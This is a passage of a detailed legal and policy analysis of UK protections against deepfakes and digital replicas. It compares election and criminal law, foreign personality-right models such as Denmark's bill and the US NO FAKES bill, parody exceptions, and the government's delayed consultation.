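| A candidate announces an unpopular policy | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A candidate warns of a bomb at polling stations | Probably not covered | Covered if the maker wanted to frighten people |
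| A minister who is not standing admits taking a bribe | Not covered | Only if the maker meant to cause harm |

Section 106 makes it easier to get an injunction before trial than defamation law does. Courts rarely grant one in defamation cases, and Local Government Lawyer explains that Parliament enacted the section to protect candidates from this problem. A judge can ban the repetition of a statement on initial evidence that it is false. For a deepfaked speech, the candidate might only need to show where she was when she supposedly gave it.

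The criminal penalty is weaker. Press Gazette's *The law, the election and thumping voters* (2001) reports a £250 fine for a journalist who falsely claimed online that a candidate in the 1997 election was gay. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose their seat, as Woolas did, but that penalty can't be applied to an anonymous account.

### Who gets to act

A criminal case costs the victim nothing, and police can seize a suspect's phone and get account records, which may be the only way to identify who posted a deepfake. A personality right would give her neither advantage, but it would let her decide whether to sue.

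Police may have more urgent work than a victim's case, and prosecutors may think the evidence is too weak. The Director of Public Prosecutions has a statutory duty to make inquiries into election offences and prosecute them, but the CPS's *Election Offences* (2019) notes that even this duty depends on what the circumstances appear to require. A conviction gives victims no licence fee, though a criminal court can order the offender to pay compensation, taking account of what he can afford. Victims can also sue for misuse of private information.

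Most of the replicas that worry Equity are not sexual and do not concern elections. These laws do not make it a crime to clone a narrator's voice, put an actor's scan in another film, or use a famous voice in a museum's audio guide. Fraud law covers some commercial deepfakes, such as a fake celebrity who persuades people to invest in a bogus scheme. It may also cover the vitamin advert in Case A, because the company lies about the endorsement to make money. But the narrator in Case B has no crime to report to the police, and platforms have no duty under the Online Safety Act to look for her cloned voice.

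### The colleague's video and the hospital speech

If the man in Case C made the video after 6 February 2026, he committed at least two offences by creating an intimate image of his former colleague without her consent and then sharing it. He sent it to people they both know, which is good evidence that he wanted to humiliate her, so he could face up to two years in prison. He is liable even though he made no money and some viewers knew the video was fake.

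She should save evidence of the posts, go to the police and report the video to the website, which should remove it within 48 hours. She can also create a fingerprint of the video through StopNCII so that participating platforms can block copies. These steps are free. The law is weaker if the website ignores her, because Ofcom will not take up her individual case and may need months to act against the site. Parliament has approved court orders that would make offenders delete such images, but the orders are not yet in force.

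A personality right would add less for her than for anyone else in the four cases. It could let her recover damages without a conviction, but she probably already has a claim for misuse of private information.

The candidate in Case D has much less protection. The video is false and its maker presumably wants her to lose, but section 106 probably does not apply because a plan to close a hospital is a political position. The false communications offence does not apply either, unless the maker also meant to cause real psychological or physical harm. If the video is not criminal, the Online Safety Act does not require the platform to remove it, although the platform may do so under its own rules.

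Small changes to the script could make the video illegal. If the candidate appeared to say that a property developer had paid her to close the hospital, the video would accuse her of corruption, and section 106 would probably apply. She could then ask a judge for an urgent injunction, if she could find out in time who runs the account. The legal position would also change if the account were working for a foreign state, because foreign interference is a serious crime and a priority offence for platforms.

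## How such a right could be written, and the objections to it

Criminal law does little for the narrator whose voice a company cloned, or for the candidate whose hospital speech was faked. A new civil right might do more, and Parliament could draw on the personality rights that several other places have written or are trying to write. Their drafters had to decide who holds the right, whether the holder can sell it, how long it lasts after death, whether platforms and toolmakers are liable, and which uses need no permission. Most objections to a British right concern one of these decisions.

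### Where the foreign laws stand

British campaigners often cite Denmark, but they disagree about whether its law has passed. Onwurah, the MP behind the digital twin bill, writes that Denmark has already granted its citizens ownership of their likenesses, whereas Caulfield's voice petition refers only to "legislative proposals". Caulfield is right that the law has not passed. A broad group of Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and the government's draft set a start date of 1 July 2026, but no law was in place by then. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* (2026) still described it as a proposal, Bill L 49.

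The details here come from the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission before introducing the bill. The Commission replied on 3 February 2026 with what Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* calls an opinion. Denmark only had to take the reply into account, so it did not block the plan. Cyprus's parliament added a similar right to its copyright law in March 2026, ahead of Denmark, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

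In the United States, publicity rights have so far been left to the states. Tennessee updated its law in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The NO FAKES bill would in effect create the first federal right of this kind, as Music Business Worldwide's *As AI deepfakes spread, Denmark plans to give individual citizens copyright ownership* explains. Senators from both parties reintroduced it in April 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee was due to vote on it on 18 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Even with the committee's approval, both houses of Congress would still have to pass the bill.

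French courts derived a right to one's image from the civil code's guarantee of private life. A 1907 German statute requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or displays their picture, and German judges later developed a wider personality right that also covers voices. Guernsey, a Channel island that makes its own laws, has kept a register of image rights since December 2012.

| Law | Status | Who holds the right | After death |
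|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's bill | Introduced October 2026, still a proposal on 9 November | Everyone | 50 years |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Everyone | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs use it |
| NO FAKES bill | Senate committee vote due in June 2026 | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| French image right | In force | Everyone | Ends at death |
| German image right | In force | Everyone | 10 years |
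| Guernsey's image right | In force since December 2012 | Anyone who registers | Renewable indefinitely |

### Who holds the right

Guernsey's register is the easiest model for companies to follow, because they can look up who owns an image and whom to ask. An applicant can register a name, face, voice or gesture. But registration suits people who expect others to exploit their image. The woman in Case C would not have paid to register her face before her former colleague misused it. Registration would not have helped her either, because the Guernsey right only covers uses for commercial or financial gain.

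Denmark would protect everybody automatically, including foreigners. Section 73a of its draft law forbids anyone to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics without that person's consent. An imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with the real person. The victim does not have to show that the publisher meant harm, and the publisher must prove that the victim consented. A similar British law would cover unauthorised replicas even when they are not malicious, a point that Equity's letter leaves unclear.

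The Danish right is narrower in one respect than the one the letter asks for. The signatories want to stop people from making malicious replicas, but the Danish right applies only once a replica is published, and the official notes accept that someone could show one at a private party. In Case C, the right would cover the video on the website, but perhaps not the copies the man sent to people they both know.

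Section 65a would give Danish performers an additional right against realistic imitations of their performances. The notes give the example of a cloned reading of a book, which sounds very like Case B. The narrator might still lose if the court asked whether ordinary listeners would mistake the clone for her, because few know her voice. Section 65a also covers only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area, so unless Denmark extended it, a narrator living in Leeds would have to rely on the general right.

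In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded a well-known dubbing actor €4,000, based on what a licence would have cost, after a YouTube channel used an AI imitation of his voice. The decision is encouraging for performers with famous voices, but it doesn't settle what happens when hardly anyone recognises the voice.

### Can anyone own a mannerism?

Because Equity includes "mannerisms", the right could be criticised as too vague, and an American case shows how far such protection can extend. In the late 1980s Samsung advertised video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and jewellery, standing beside a board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. The robot had neither her face nor her voice, but a federal appeals court let her claim go ahead because the advert evoked her identity, and a jury awarded her $403,000. Alex Kozinski, one of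 the court's judges, objected that the ruling let celebrities control anything that reminded the public of them.

The Danish draft lists movements among the protected characteristics, but it reasonably protects a single feature only if people could confuse an imitation of it with the person. A shrug would almost never pass that test, though a distinctive voice may. Samsung's robot would fail it because nobody could mistake the robot for White. The NO FAKES bill avoids the problem by covering only voices and visual likenesses.

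Both solutions leave out performers whose faces the audience never sees. If software copied a motion-capture dancer's movements onto an animated creature, the Danish right would probably not protect her, because the notes exclude fantasy beings that nobody would take for a real person. (The notes suggest that discreet fangs or elven ears might leave an imitation realistic, but neon green skin and pink eyes would not.) A drafter could protect such performers by extending performers' rights to close imitations of a recorded performance, which would be safer than giving everyone a right in the way they move.

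### Selling the right

Tennessee treats identity as ordinary property. The holder can license it or assign it outright, and a record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. This helps a singer who cannot afford a lawyer and makes the right more valuable to a buyer.

The American law professor Jennifer Rothman has long warned that people may lose control of their own identities if others can buy the right to them. A young actor who signed away that right might later need the buyer's permission to appear as a replica in her own film.

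The version of NO FAKES introduced in 2025 doesn't let anyone assign the right during their lifetime. They can license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that gives a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's licence lasts at most five years and ends when the child turns 18. A clause that let a studio use an actor's likeness "in any production" would probably be too vague to be valid.

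California regulates the performer's contract instead of the right. Since January 2025, a clause has been unenforceable if it lets a producer use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. All three conditions must apply, so a producer can avoid the rule by describing the uses properly, but that still helps the performer because she learns what she is agreeing to.

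Denmark's general right would require consent to be voluntary, specific and informed, and would let the person withdraw it at any time. If an actor let a games company use her replica for three years and withdrew consent after one, the company could not publish anything new with the replica, but whatever it had already published would remain lawful. The contract would not end automatically, so she might owe the company compensation for breaking it.

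This would be difficult for film producers, since a studio needs to know that its leading actor cannot pull out halfway through production. The Danish performers' right is more stable. It follows copyright's rules on transfer and inheritance, and collective bodies could license it for many performers at once. Denmark would therefore have a personal right for everyone and a tradeable one for performers, which is close to Equity's reported policy.

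The NO FAKES rules on sales look like the better starting point for Britain, because they give a studio ten years of certainty while preventing a permanent sale. Parliament would also have to decide what to do about existing contracts. The Danish draft leaves alone agreements made before the law takes effect. That is fair to companies that have already paid, but it would do little for an actor who has signed a very broad licence.

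### After death

In France, the image right ends when the person dies, and relatives can sue only over harm to themselves. In Germany, relatives have a say over pictures of the person for ten years after the death. In Tennessee, heirs hold the right for ten years, then keep it until two years pass without commercial use. An estate that is still selling, such as Elvis Presley's, could therefore keep the right for as long as sales continue.

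NO FAKES has a similar rule, with a maximum of 70 years. Heirs get ten years and can renew for five years at a time if they have recently made public use of the dead person's voice or likeness. Guernsey will register the image of someone who has been dead for almost a century.

These commercial tests favour the families of famous people. If the woman in Case C died, her relatives would have no advertising or merchandise to show, so under NO FAKES their protection would end after ten years even if the video was still circulating. Denmark's flat 50-year term applies to all families alike. The Danish notes justify the term on the grounds that a replica can distress relatives and introduce false material into the historical record. They reject a permanent right because it would restrict expression too much.

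Fifty years is still a long time for historians and film-makers. Margaret Thatcher died in 2013, so under the Danish rule nobody could publish a realistic replica of her without consent until the end of 2063, unless an exception applied. The statute would also need to say who gives consent for the dead, since family members may disagree. Relatives probably need protection most in the years just after a death. A term of ten or twenty years would protect them then without making every historical drama depend on a family's approval.

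### Platforms and toolmakers

Denmark's main aim is to get replicas taken down. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to deal with illegal content once somebody reports it, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the Danish draft would provide the legal basis for using this reporting process against unauthorised imitations. The victim would report a video, and the platform would have to act or risk liability. But Danish law applies only in Denmark, so the same video could stay visible abroad.

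Copying section 73a would not achieve this result in Britain, because the Digital Services Act does not apply there and the Online Safety Act is limited to criminal content. Without a separate removal duty, the candidate in Case D would have a better claim against the person behind the anonymous account but no quicker way to get the video removed.

American senators want platforms to do more than remove replicas on request. According to Tech Times, the NO FAKES bill would require platforms to monitor for replicas and could make them liable for up to $750,000 per work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes the bill partly because it expects platforms to install filters that also block lawful parody and commentary. Performers can reply that removing one copy achieves little if another appears an hour later.

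Both points are sound, but they apply to different kinds of monitoring. Software can recognise an exact copy of a removed video without judging what the video means. It is much worse at identifying whether a new video of a politician is a joke. A duty to block known copies would give victims most of the benefit without requiring platforms to scan everything for resemblances. A platform that could be liable may still delete borderline jokes to be safe, so the comedian would need a way to appeal.

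Tennessee also makes toolmakers liable if the "primary purpose or function" of their product is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. NO FAKES is narrower, covering only products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular, identified people. It would cover an app sold as a Taylor Swift voice generator, but probably not a general video generator. The bill leaves most general tools alone, so YouTube can support it even though its owner, Google, objects to wider liability for toolmakers on the grounds that it would discourage creative software.

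KreaKom, which represents Danish advertising and communication agencies, raised the same worry about innovation, arguing that special Danish rules would stifle creativity and slow AI development. An MP, Katrine Daugaard, put this criticism to the culture minister in October 2025 and asked whether the government had considered an EU-wide solution instead, according to Folketinget's *KUU Alm.del* (2025). Her question was reasonable, because a company that publishes across Europe would rather follow one EU rule than 27 national ones.

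The claim about AI development is weaker. The Danish right covers publishing a replica, not training a model, so developers could keep building their software. Danish agencies would not lose much either, because Danish marketing law already requires consent to use a person's picture in an advert. A similar right would change more for British advertisers, whose own code often only urges them to get permission. They would have to pay to use some famous faces they can now use for free, and that payment is the main purpose of the right for performers.

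A civil right works poorly against someone the victim cannot identify. The 2025 version of NO FAKES would let a victim use a subpoena, a formal legal demand, to make a platform name the person who posted a replica. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that people could abuse this to unmask their critics. A British court can already order a platform to reveal a user's identity, but the application costs money and takes time, and the details may lead to a false name in another country. When a deepfake's maker is anonymous or foreign, quick removal will usually help the victim more than the right to sue.

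### Parody, news and biography

The most serious objection is that such a right could restrict free expression, because people could also use it to stop replicas that they find unwelcome. The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not apply to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their health, reputation or property. The October bill has the same limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

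Justitia, a Danish free-speech think tank, objects that this limit could create uncertainty for satirists because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A written question to the minister, published in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, repeated the concern and asked for documented cases in which deepfakes had threatened Danish democracy.

The examples in the notes to the draft partly address Justitia's objection. Satire could lose its protection if a realistic imitation of a police chief appeared to encourage vigilante justice, or if a celebrity appeared to urge viewers to make large financial transactions. Comedians would be safer when the joke is more obvious. According to the notes, politicians should also tolerate more than private people. But a comedian who misjudged his audience could still be liable, because it would not matter whether the publisher realised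 that people might believe the video.

Stampe admits the line will be hard to draw, and she would leave it to the courts. According to B.T., someone turned one of her photographs into a video in which she seemed to speak, and she found it invasive even if it said "satire" at the end or appeared on a satirical page. Her reaction is understandable, but it shows why a minister's discomfort cannot be the test. Justitia is right that comedians would have to wait for judges to clarify the rule. The Danish general right carries no criminal penalty, though, so a comedian who guessed wrong might have to remove the video and pay compensation but would not face a conviction.

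News reporting is easier. The Danish draft would let journalists show a replica when necessary to inform the public about current events. A broadcaster could play part of the fake hospital speech while explaining that the candidate never gave it. It could not use the clip just to entertain viewers or brighten up a report about something else.

Biography is a bigger gap, because the Danish general right has no exception for serious drama or documentaries. A film that used a convincing replica of Thatcher to tell the story of the miners' strike would need consent unless it made plain that the footage was artificial. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, has pressed Congress to protect films about real people. An overly broad law could prevent films like *Forrest Gump* (1994), in which Tom Hanks appears to meet President Kennedy. NO FAKES exempts documentary,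 historical and biographical works, even if partly fictional, as long as they do not give the false impression that the replica is a genuine recording of the person.

This exemption makes sense for politicians, but actors have reason to dislike it. A producer could describe a film as a biography of a living star and use her replica in the leading role without paying her. Parliament could deal with this by exempting short scenes and archive-style reconstructions while requiring permission for a replica in a substantial acting role.

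Impressionists have less to fear from the Danish draft and NO FAKES, which cover only computer-generated imitations. A comedian who does Ian McKellen's voice on stage would need nobody's permission. Tennessee's definition of a voice also includes any simulation that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person. A human impressionist there may have to rely on the Act's exceptions for satire and parody, or on constitutional protection of free speech.

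The difficult cases combine a human performance with software. In 2021 Miles Fisher, an actor who looks and sounds like Tom Cruise, made a series of popular videos with a visual effects artist. Fisher supplied the voice and movements, and the artist put a replica of Cruise's face over Fisher's. Under the Danish draft, a court would ask whether viewers could mistake Fisher for Cruise and, if so, whether the videos were mainly parody.

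The right should not apply to people who resemble an actor without the help of software. In 2022 Germany's highest civil court let the producers of a Tina Turner tribute show advertise it with a singer who closely resembled her. Turner could have stopped the posters if they had falsely suggested that she supported the show or appeared in it, but the resemblance alone was not enough. The same approach would protect an unknown actress whose voice sounds like a famous person's.

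### Would smaller changes be enough?

Some critics doubt that a new right is necessary. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes both the need for new rights and the best legal framework as still debated. Denmark already has laws on identity theft, defamation, marketing and data protection. Since a 1965 case involving the actor Buster Larsen, its judges have also recognised that nobody may use a person's picture commercially without consent.

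The Danish government replies that each of these laws has a gap. The identity theft offence requires the misuse to be improper, and marketing law covers only commercial uses. In *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Rønde (2026) supports the plan as a starting point for Europe. She argues that people should not lose control of their identities merely because technology has made impersonation easy and convincing.

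The case for a new right is stronger in Britain, which has no equivalent of the Larsen rule. Even so, three amendments to existing law would provide much of the same protection. Parliament could let data protection claimants recover the fee a licence would have cost. It could treat a close digital imitation of a performance as a copy under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. And it could declare that a sexual deepfake intrudes on privacy even when it carries a label. The first two would help the narrator in Case B, and the third would help victims of obvious fakes like those in Jess Asato's case.

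Each amendment would be easier to draft than a general right, and Parliament might pass it sooner. But none of them would give much help to the candidate in Case D, or to a schoolteacher whose replica is used to advertise boilers. The redundancy objection is therefore stronger for performers, who already have several rights that Parliament could extend, than for the general public.

Another dispute is over which area of law should contain the right. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz wrote in August 2025 that Denmark had the right idea but the wrong legal framework, according to a question recorded by the Danish parliament. The question described an apparent paradox in the bill's use of copyright, which exists to help people share and exploit creative work for payment, to stop people from sharing replicas. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026)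 also examines Denmark's choice critically.

Hugenholtz's concern is important because a right written into copyright law may take on copyright's rules on sale, inheritance and duration without anyone considering whether they suit a person's face. The Danish drafters noticed this and would rename the statute the "Copyright etc. Act", since the new general right is not copyright. They also kept that right out of the collective licensing system. Bosher would put her British right in the 1988 Act, where deciding which of the Act's rules apply to it would need the same care and would matter more than the choice of statute.

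The lawyer Fairhurst (2026) raises a political objection in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*. He thinks a personality right is achievable because many countries have one, but warns that it could affect much more than AI and "could easily become bogged down in Parliament". Newspapers, photographers, advertisers and film companies would all want a say in a general image right.

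Many of those opponents would have little reason to object if the right covered only digital replicas. A newspaper could still print a photograph of an actor leaving a restaurant, and a shop could still sell a T-shirt with a genuine picture of Rihanna if buyers did not think she had approved it. Celebrities who want control of every photograph would be disappointed, but Equity's letter does not ask for that. The narrower right also better fits the letter's argument, which is about what AI has made possible.

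### A labelled parody of a famous actor

Suppose a comedian posts a two-minute AI video in which a famous actor accepts an award for reading a bus timetable aloud and tearfully thanks every stop on the route. The face and voice are convincing. The label "AI parody" stays on screen throughout, and the actor knew nothing about the video beforehand.

Under the Danish draft, the court would consider whether viewers could mistake the replica for the real actor. If they could not, section 73a would not apply, and according to the notes a clear label is strong evidence of that. If the court thought some people might still be fooled, the comedian could rely on the satire exception, because a speech about bus stops is plainly a joke and endangers nobody. The main weakness in his case is that the label appears only on screen. Under the notes, both the pictures and the soundtrack should make the joke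 clear, because people often watch videos without sound or listen without looking. The ridiculous speech probably makes it clear to anyone who is only listening.

The answer could change if the actor appeared to perform a scene from a play instead of speaking as himself. The video might then imitate a performance under section 65a, and the comedian would need copyright's parody exception, which lets the court consider whether the joke unreasonably harms the actor's interests. The exception would cover a version involving a bus timetable, but might not cover a pornographic one.

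France reaches the same result more directly. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk, its criminal code punishes people who share AI-generated images or words of a person without consent, but only if the content is neither obviously artificial nor expressly labelled as such. The label therefore protects the comedian from prosecution, even if the video isn't funny. The actor could still bring a civil claim under their image right, because a label is not consent. But French courts generally tolerate caricature, so the actor would probably lose unless the comedian was using the video to sell something.

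If a stranger reposted the video with the label cropped out, the result in both countries would depend much more on the script. Reposting the bus speech would probably be safe, but a more plausible speech, in which the actor announced his retirement, could mislead people without the label. The stranger would be responsible for the cropped version, and the actor would have little reason to sue the comedian who had labelled the original.

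Equity's proposal is the least favourable to the comedian, because the union has not published an exception for parody. If the right covers every unauthorised replica, the actor could have the video removed because he never agreed to it. If it covers only malicious replicas, the comedian would probably be safe, although he and the actor might dispute whether the video was affectionate or cruel. Human rights law would also require judges to consider freedom of expression, but a comedian should not need an expensive trial to find out whether he can post a parody.

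Parliament could solve this by borrowing the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche that it added to copyright law in 2014, which applies only to fair uses. The bus speech would almost certainly qualify, but not if the comedian also had the actor's replica recommend vitamin pills that the comedian was selling.

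## What the government has promised and done

Ministers have yet to decide whether to create a personality right. They first consulted the public on digital replicas in December 2024. Since then, they have made several kinds of sexual deepfake a crime, but they have promised only a second consultation on a general personality right.

### Two questions in a copyright consultation

The first consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It was mainly about whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on books, music and films. The consultation paper, the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, contains two questions about replicas near the end. One was how far the government's proposals on transparency and data mining would give people "sufficient control over the use of their image and voice in AI outputs".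 The other invited people to share their experience of replicas, or evidence about them.

The first question was strange because those proposals concerned the material used to train a model. If a company had to disclose its training data, the narrator in Case B might be able to prove that it had used her audiobooks, but she still could not stop it from selling her voice.

Chris Bryant, then a minister, told MPs the day after the consultation's launch that publicity rights were "a significant question that we will ask during the consultation". He also said there was an argument for a UK law and mentioned the laws in California and Tennessee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But neither of the two questions mentioned publicity rights, or asked who should hold a new right and whether they could sell it. Ministers therefore learned that people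 were worried about replicas, but not much about which law they wanted.

### Why the copyright plan failed

The government had wanted to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected this, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Creative workers said it would devalue their work and opting out would be impractical, while some AI developers and researchers thought the plan was stricter than the rules abroad and would not attract investment. The dispute continued in Parliament during debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The resulting Act required ministers to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by 18 March 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright UK government backs away from exceptions for AI training* explains. They met the deadline, dropped their preference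 for the opt-out plan and put off any change to copyright law until they had better evidence. Ministers could still deal with replicas separately, because replicas also harm people who own no copyright, and a decision on training would not settle how people may use someone's face. But the Act did not require the report to cover replicas, so ministers had no legal deadline for dealing with them.

The government made little progress on replicas in the meantime. In July 2025 it set up expert groups on AI and copyright, one of which discussed replicas. That December, Baroness Twycross told the House of Lords that the government was still considering the responses and that any intervention needed care because of the "complex legal landscape", according to Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2025).

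### The Lords committee

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on AI and copyright in March 2026, shortly before the government did. The peers concluded that copyright law was not out of date. They blamed AI companies for using works without a licence and for revealing too little about their training data.

By contrast, the Communications and Digital Committee thought the law on likeness was inadequate. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* says the committee found that creators and performers cannot challenge harmful imitations of their "distinctive style" because the UK has no robust personality right. The committee wanted the government to close this gap.

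The finding supports Equity, but it is too broad in two ways. Some performers can already challenge an imitation, as the film star in Case A could by suing for passing off. Style is also different from identity. A chatbot that writes a short story in the manner of a living novelist copies her style without replicating her appearance or voice. A right that covered style would restrict far more than deepfakes, and Equity's letter does not ask for one. Some members of the government's own expert group wanted a new right to cover work in the style of well-known creators, while others thought that was a separate problem.

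### The government's account of the problem

The chapter on replicas in the government's report begins by explaining why the law fell behind. Realistic impersonation used to be rare and usually involved a public figure or an obvious crime, so a patchwork of laws could deal with it. AI has made convincing replicas cheap to make, and imitations now harm ordinary people, sometimes without breaking any law.

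Eight months before the actors wrote to ministers, the UK government concluded that existing protections do not give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice or access to realistic remedies". This is a more accurate version of the claim in Equity's letter that there are "no protections in place".

The chapter lists five kinds of harm: commercial imitation, damage to reputation, deception, sexual abuse, and material that is itself criminal, such as a fake endorsement of a banned terrorist group. These include the three harms in the actors' letter. The government's list also covers fraud, which the letter leaves out, and the risk that real victims of child abuse go unidentified because police may have to work out whether the child in an image is real. Few campaigners mention that risk.

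Two of the examples come from entertainment. In April 2023 somebody released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used AI to imitate the singers Drake and The Weeknd. It had over nine million views and streams before it was taken down. Somebody else cloned Stephen Fry's voice to narrate a documentary without his permission. Fry later signed Equity's letter.

The government also wants to protect useful replicas. A dubbed film can keep an actor's own voice in another language, and a disabled person can speak through a personalised synthetic voice. The makers of the latest Indiana Jones film used the technology to make Harrison Ford look younger. None of these examples is an argument against a right that depends on consent, since the person can agree to the use. The government also lists putting a dead actor in a new film as a possible use, but in that case the actor can no longer agree.

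### Gaps in the law

The government finds much the same gaps in performers' rights, trade marks and copyright as practising lawyers do. Officials noted that no court has yet decided whether passing off applies to an unauthorised replica. They were unsure whether a song labelled "AI-generated" would misrepresent anything, and *Irvine* only partly resolves that doubt.

The government admits that its evidence on performers signing away their rights is "anecdotal". This weakness matters because if most actors have already assigned their performers' rights to producers, extending those rights to cover imitations would mainly benefit the producers. A survey of contracts would help ministers choose between amending performers' rights and creating a new right that performers cannot sell.

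The chapter gives privacy and data protection only a few sentences because the consultation asked no questions about them. As a result, it covers the laws that protect stars better than those most useful to the women in Cases B and C. A second consultation needs to correct this, or ministers could create a new right without knowing how much of the problem better enforcement of data protection law would solve.

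### What people told the government

Most people who answered the first question said the copyright proposals would not give them enough control over their image and voice. This is good evidence of concern in the creative industries, but it does not measure public opinion, because most of the consultation's responses came from those industries and many repeated or built on template letters.

Warner and Sony supplied some of the most concrete evidence. They reported that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services in recent years, and that takedown notices had mixed success. A narrator working alone will find it much harder to get clones removed than two of the world's largest music companies.

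Supporters of a new law disagreed about its form. Equity asked for new image rights and stronger performers' rights, while the Council of Music Makers, which represents musicians and songwriters, wanted a specific right against replicas. Some performers wanted control that they could not sell. Organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted rights that could be transferred, since they earn money from the rights that performers transfer. A general promise to protect "creators" cannot satisfy both groups, because ministers would still have to decide whether performers can sell the new rights.

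Film and television producers and technology companies generally thought existing law was adequate if enforced. The Motion Picture Association warned about the effect of a new law on free expression. Pact also opposed a new law and asked instead for transparency about AI training. It has since offered Equity contractual limits on replicas. The two positions are compatible because a producer can negotiate a contract and budget for its cost, whereas a statute would also give rights to people the producer has never dealt with.

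Others wanted ministers to slow down. The AI company Anthropic asked for rules narrow enough not to obstruct "new creativity and expression". The industry body Creative UK and the academic Mathilde Pavis suggested more research first, and Pavis proposed mapping the whole trade in replicas.

Officials then met representatives of performers, rights holders, producers and collecting societies. According to the government, all the representatives of creators, rights holders and trade bodies argued that current law was insufficient, and a personality right had the most support. This is hard to reconcile with the producers' written responses. The producers may have objected less to the claim that the law is insufficient than to the proposed solution, or the government's summary may be slightly imprecise, so it would be risky to cite the meetings as proof that the industry agrees.

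### What ministers said about a personality right

The government had set out four numbered options for AI training but no equivalent list for digital replicas. Respondents had suggested a general personality right, a narrower right against replicas, and changes to performers' rights, but ministers did not choose between these or describe how any of them would work.

The government promised to consider "whether it would be beneficial to introduce a new digital replica or personality right". At the end of the replica chapter, it said only that it would consider whether a personality right "may be appropriate". Neither statement commits it to legislate, and it could keep both promises by consulting and then taking no further action.

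The chapter is more encouraging about who might benefit, describing a "potential case" for giving better control to public figures, creative professionals and the general public. Ministers also plan to consider stronger commercial protections, and whether these should form part of wider safeguards for everybody. Equity's reported policy also includes both commercial protections and wider safeguards.

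The government says it may prohibit further kinds of "unacceptable imitation". Equity's letter instead uses the words "unauthorised" and "malicious". Ministers might accept a museum's respectful audio guide even if it cloned an actor's voice without asking him, and he would still lose his fee. A test of acceptability would also leave judges to decide what is decent or fair in each case, so its results would be harder to predict than those of a consent test with listed exceptions.

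### The missed summer

Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, and Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, wrote to the Commons culture committee on the day of the report. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP, Secretary of State for Culture* (2026), they named replicas as one of four new areas of work. The others were the labelling of AI-generated content, creators' control over their works online, and support for small creative organisations.

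The replica consultation was due to begin in the summer, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. Wiggin initially gave the timing as "later this year", but its *AI copyright and the creative industries government responds to committee report* records that the government repeated the summer date in its response to the Lords committee, published on 15 May.

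By the end of summer, more than five months after promising a consultation, the government had not launched one. In late August, about 80 actors signed the "Save Our Voices Now" letter against voice cloning. A government spokesperson replied that "we have announced we will launch a consultation", according to The JC's *Matt Lucas among stars calling for law to protect against AI*. On 1 September, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government had said it would consult, following sustained pressure from the entertainment industry.

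In her speech to the Labour conference on 30 September, Nandy promised to "call time on the violent indifference" towards online abuse, after the television presenter Georgia Harrison had described how somebody put private footage of her online without permission. That pledge matters to the woman in Case C, but the criminal law already covers most of what happened to her. Equity still asked for personality rights in its reply, which suggests that Nandy had not offered them.

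On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety. The government had recently reorganised its departments, and she said it was unclear which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. Her six questions in *AI and copyright* (2026) included who was responsible and when he expected to launch the replica consultation "originally scheduled for summer 2026". She also asked whether the government would still publish an interim report on AI labelling in the autumn.

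Dinenage wanted answers by 30 October. Murray does not appear to have published any by 5 December.

The reorganisation probably explains part of the delay. In March, Nandy's and Kendall's departments shared the policy. Nandy's department has since added "Digital" to its name, and Andy Burnham was prime minister by the time of the actors' letter, as Europa Press noted. New ministers often want to review inherited policies, and officials can't easily launch a consultation before they know who will sign it. The replica consultation also had no legal deadline, which probably added to the delay. Ministers published the copyright report on the last day the Act allowed, but only their own promise committed them to the consultation.

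### The answer to the actors

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport responded to the actors' letter through the press on 30 November. According to Inquisitr, it said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that a consultation on digital replicas would begin before the end of the year. It was not clear whether Nandy had answered the signatories directly.

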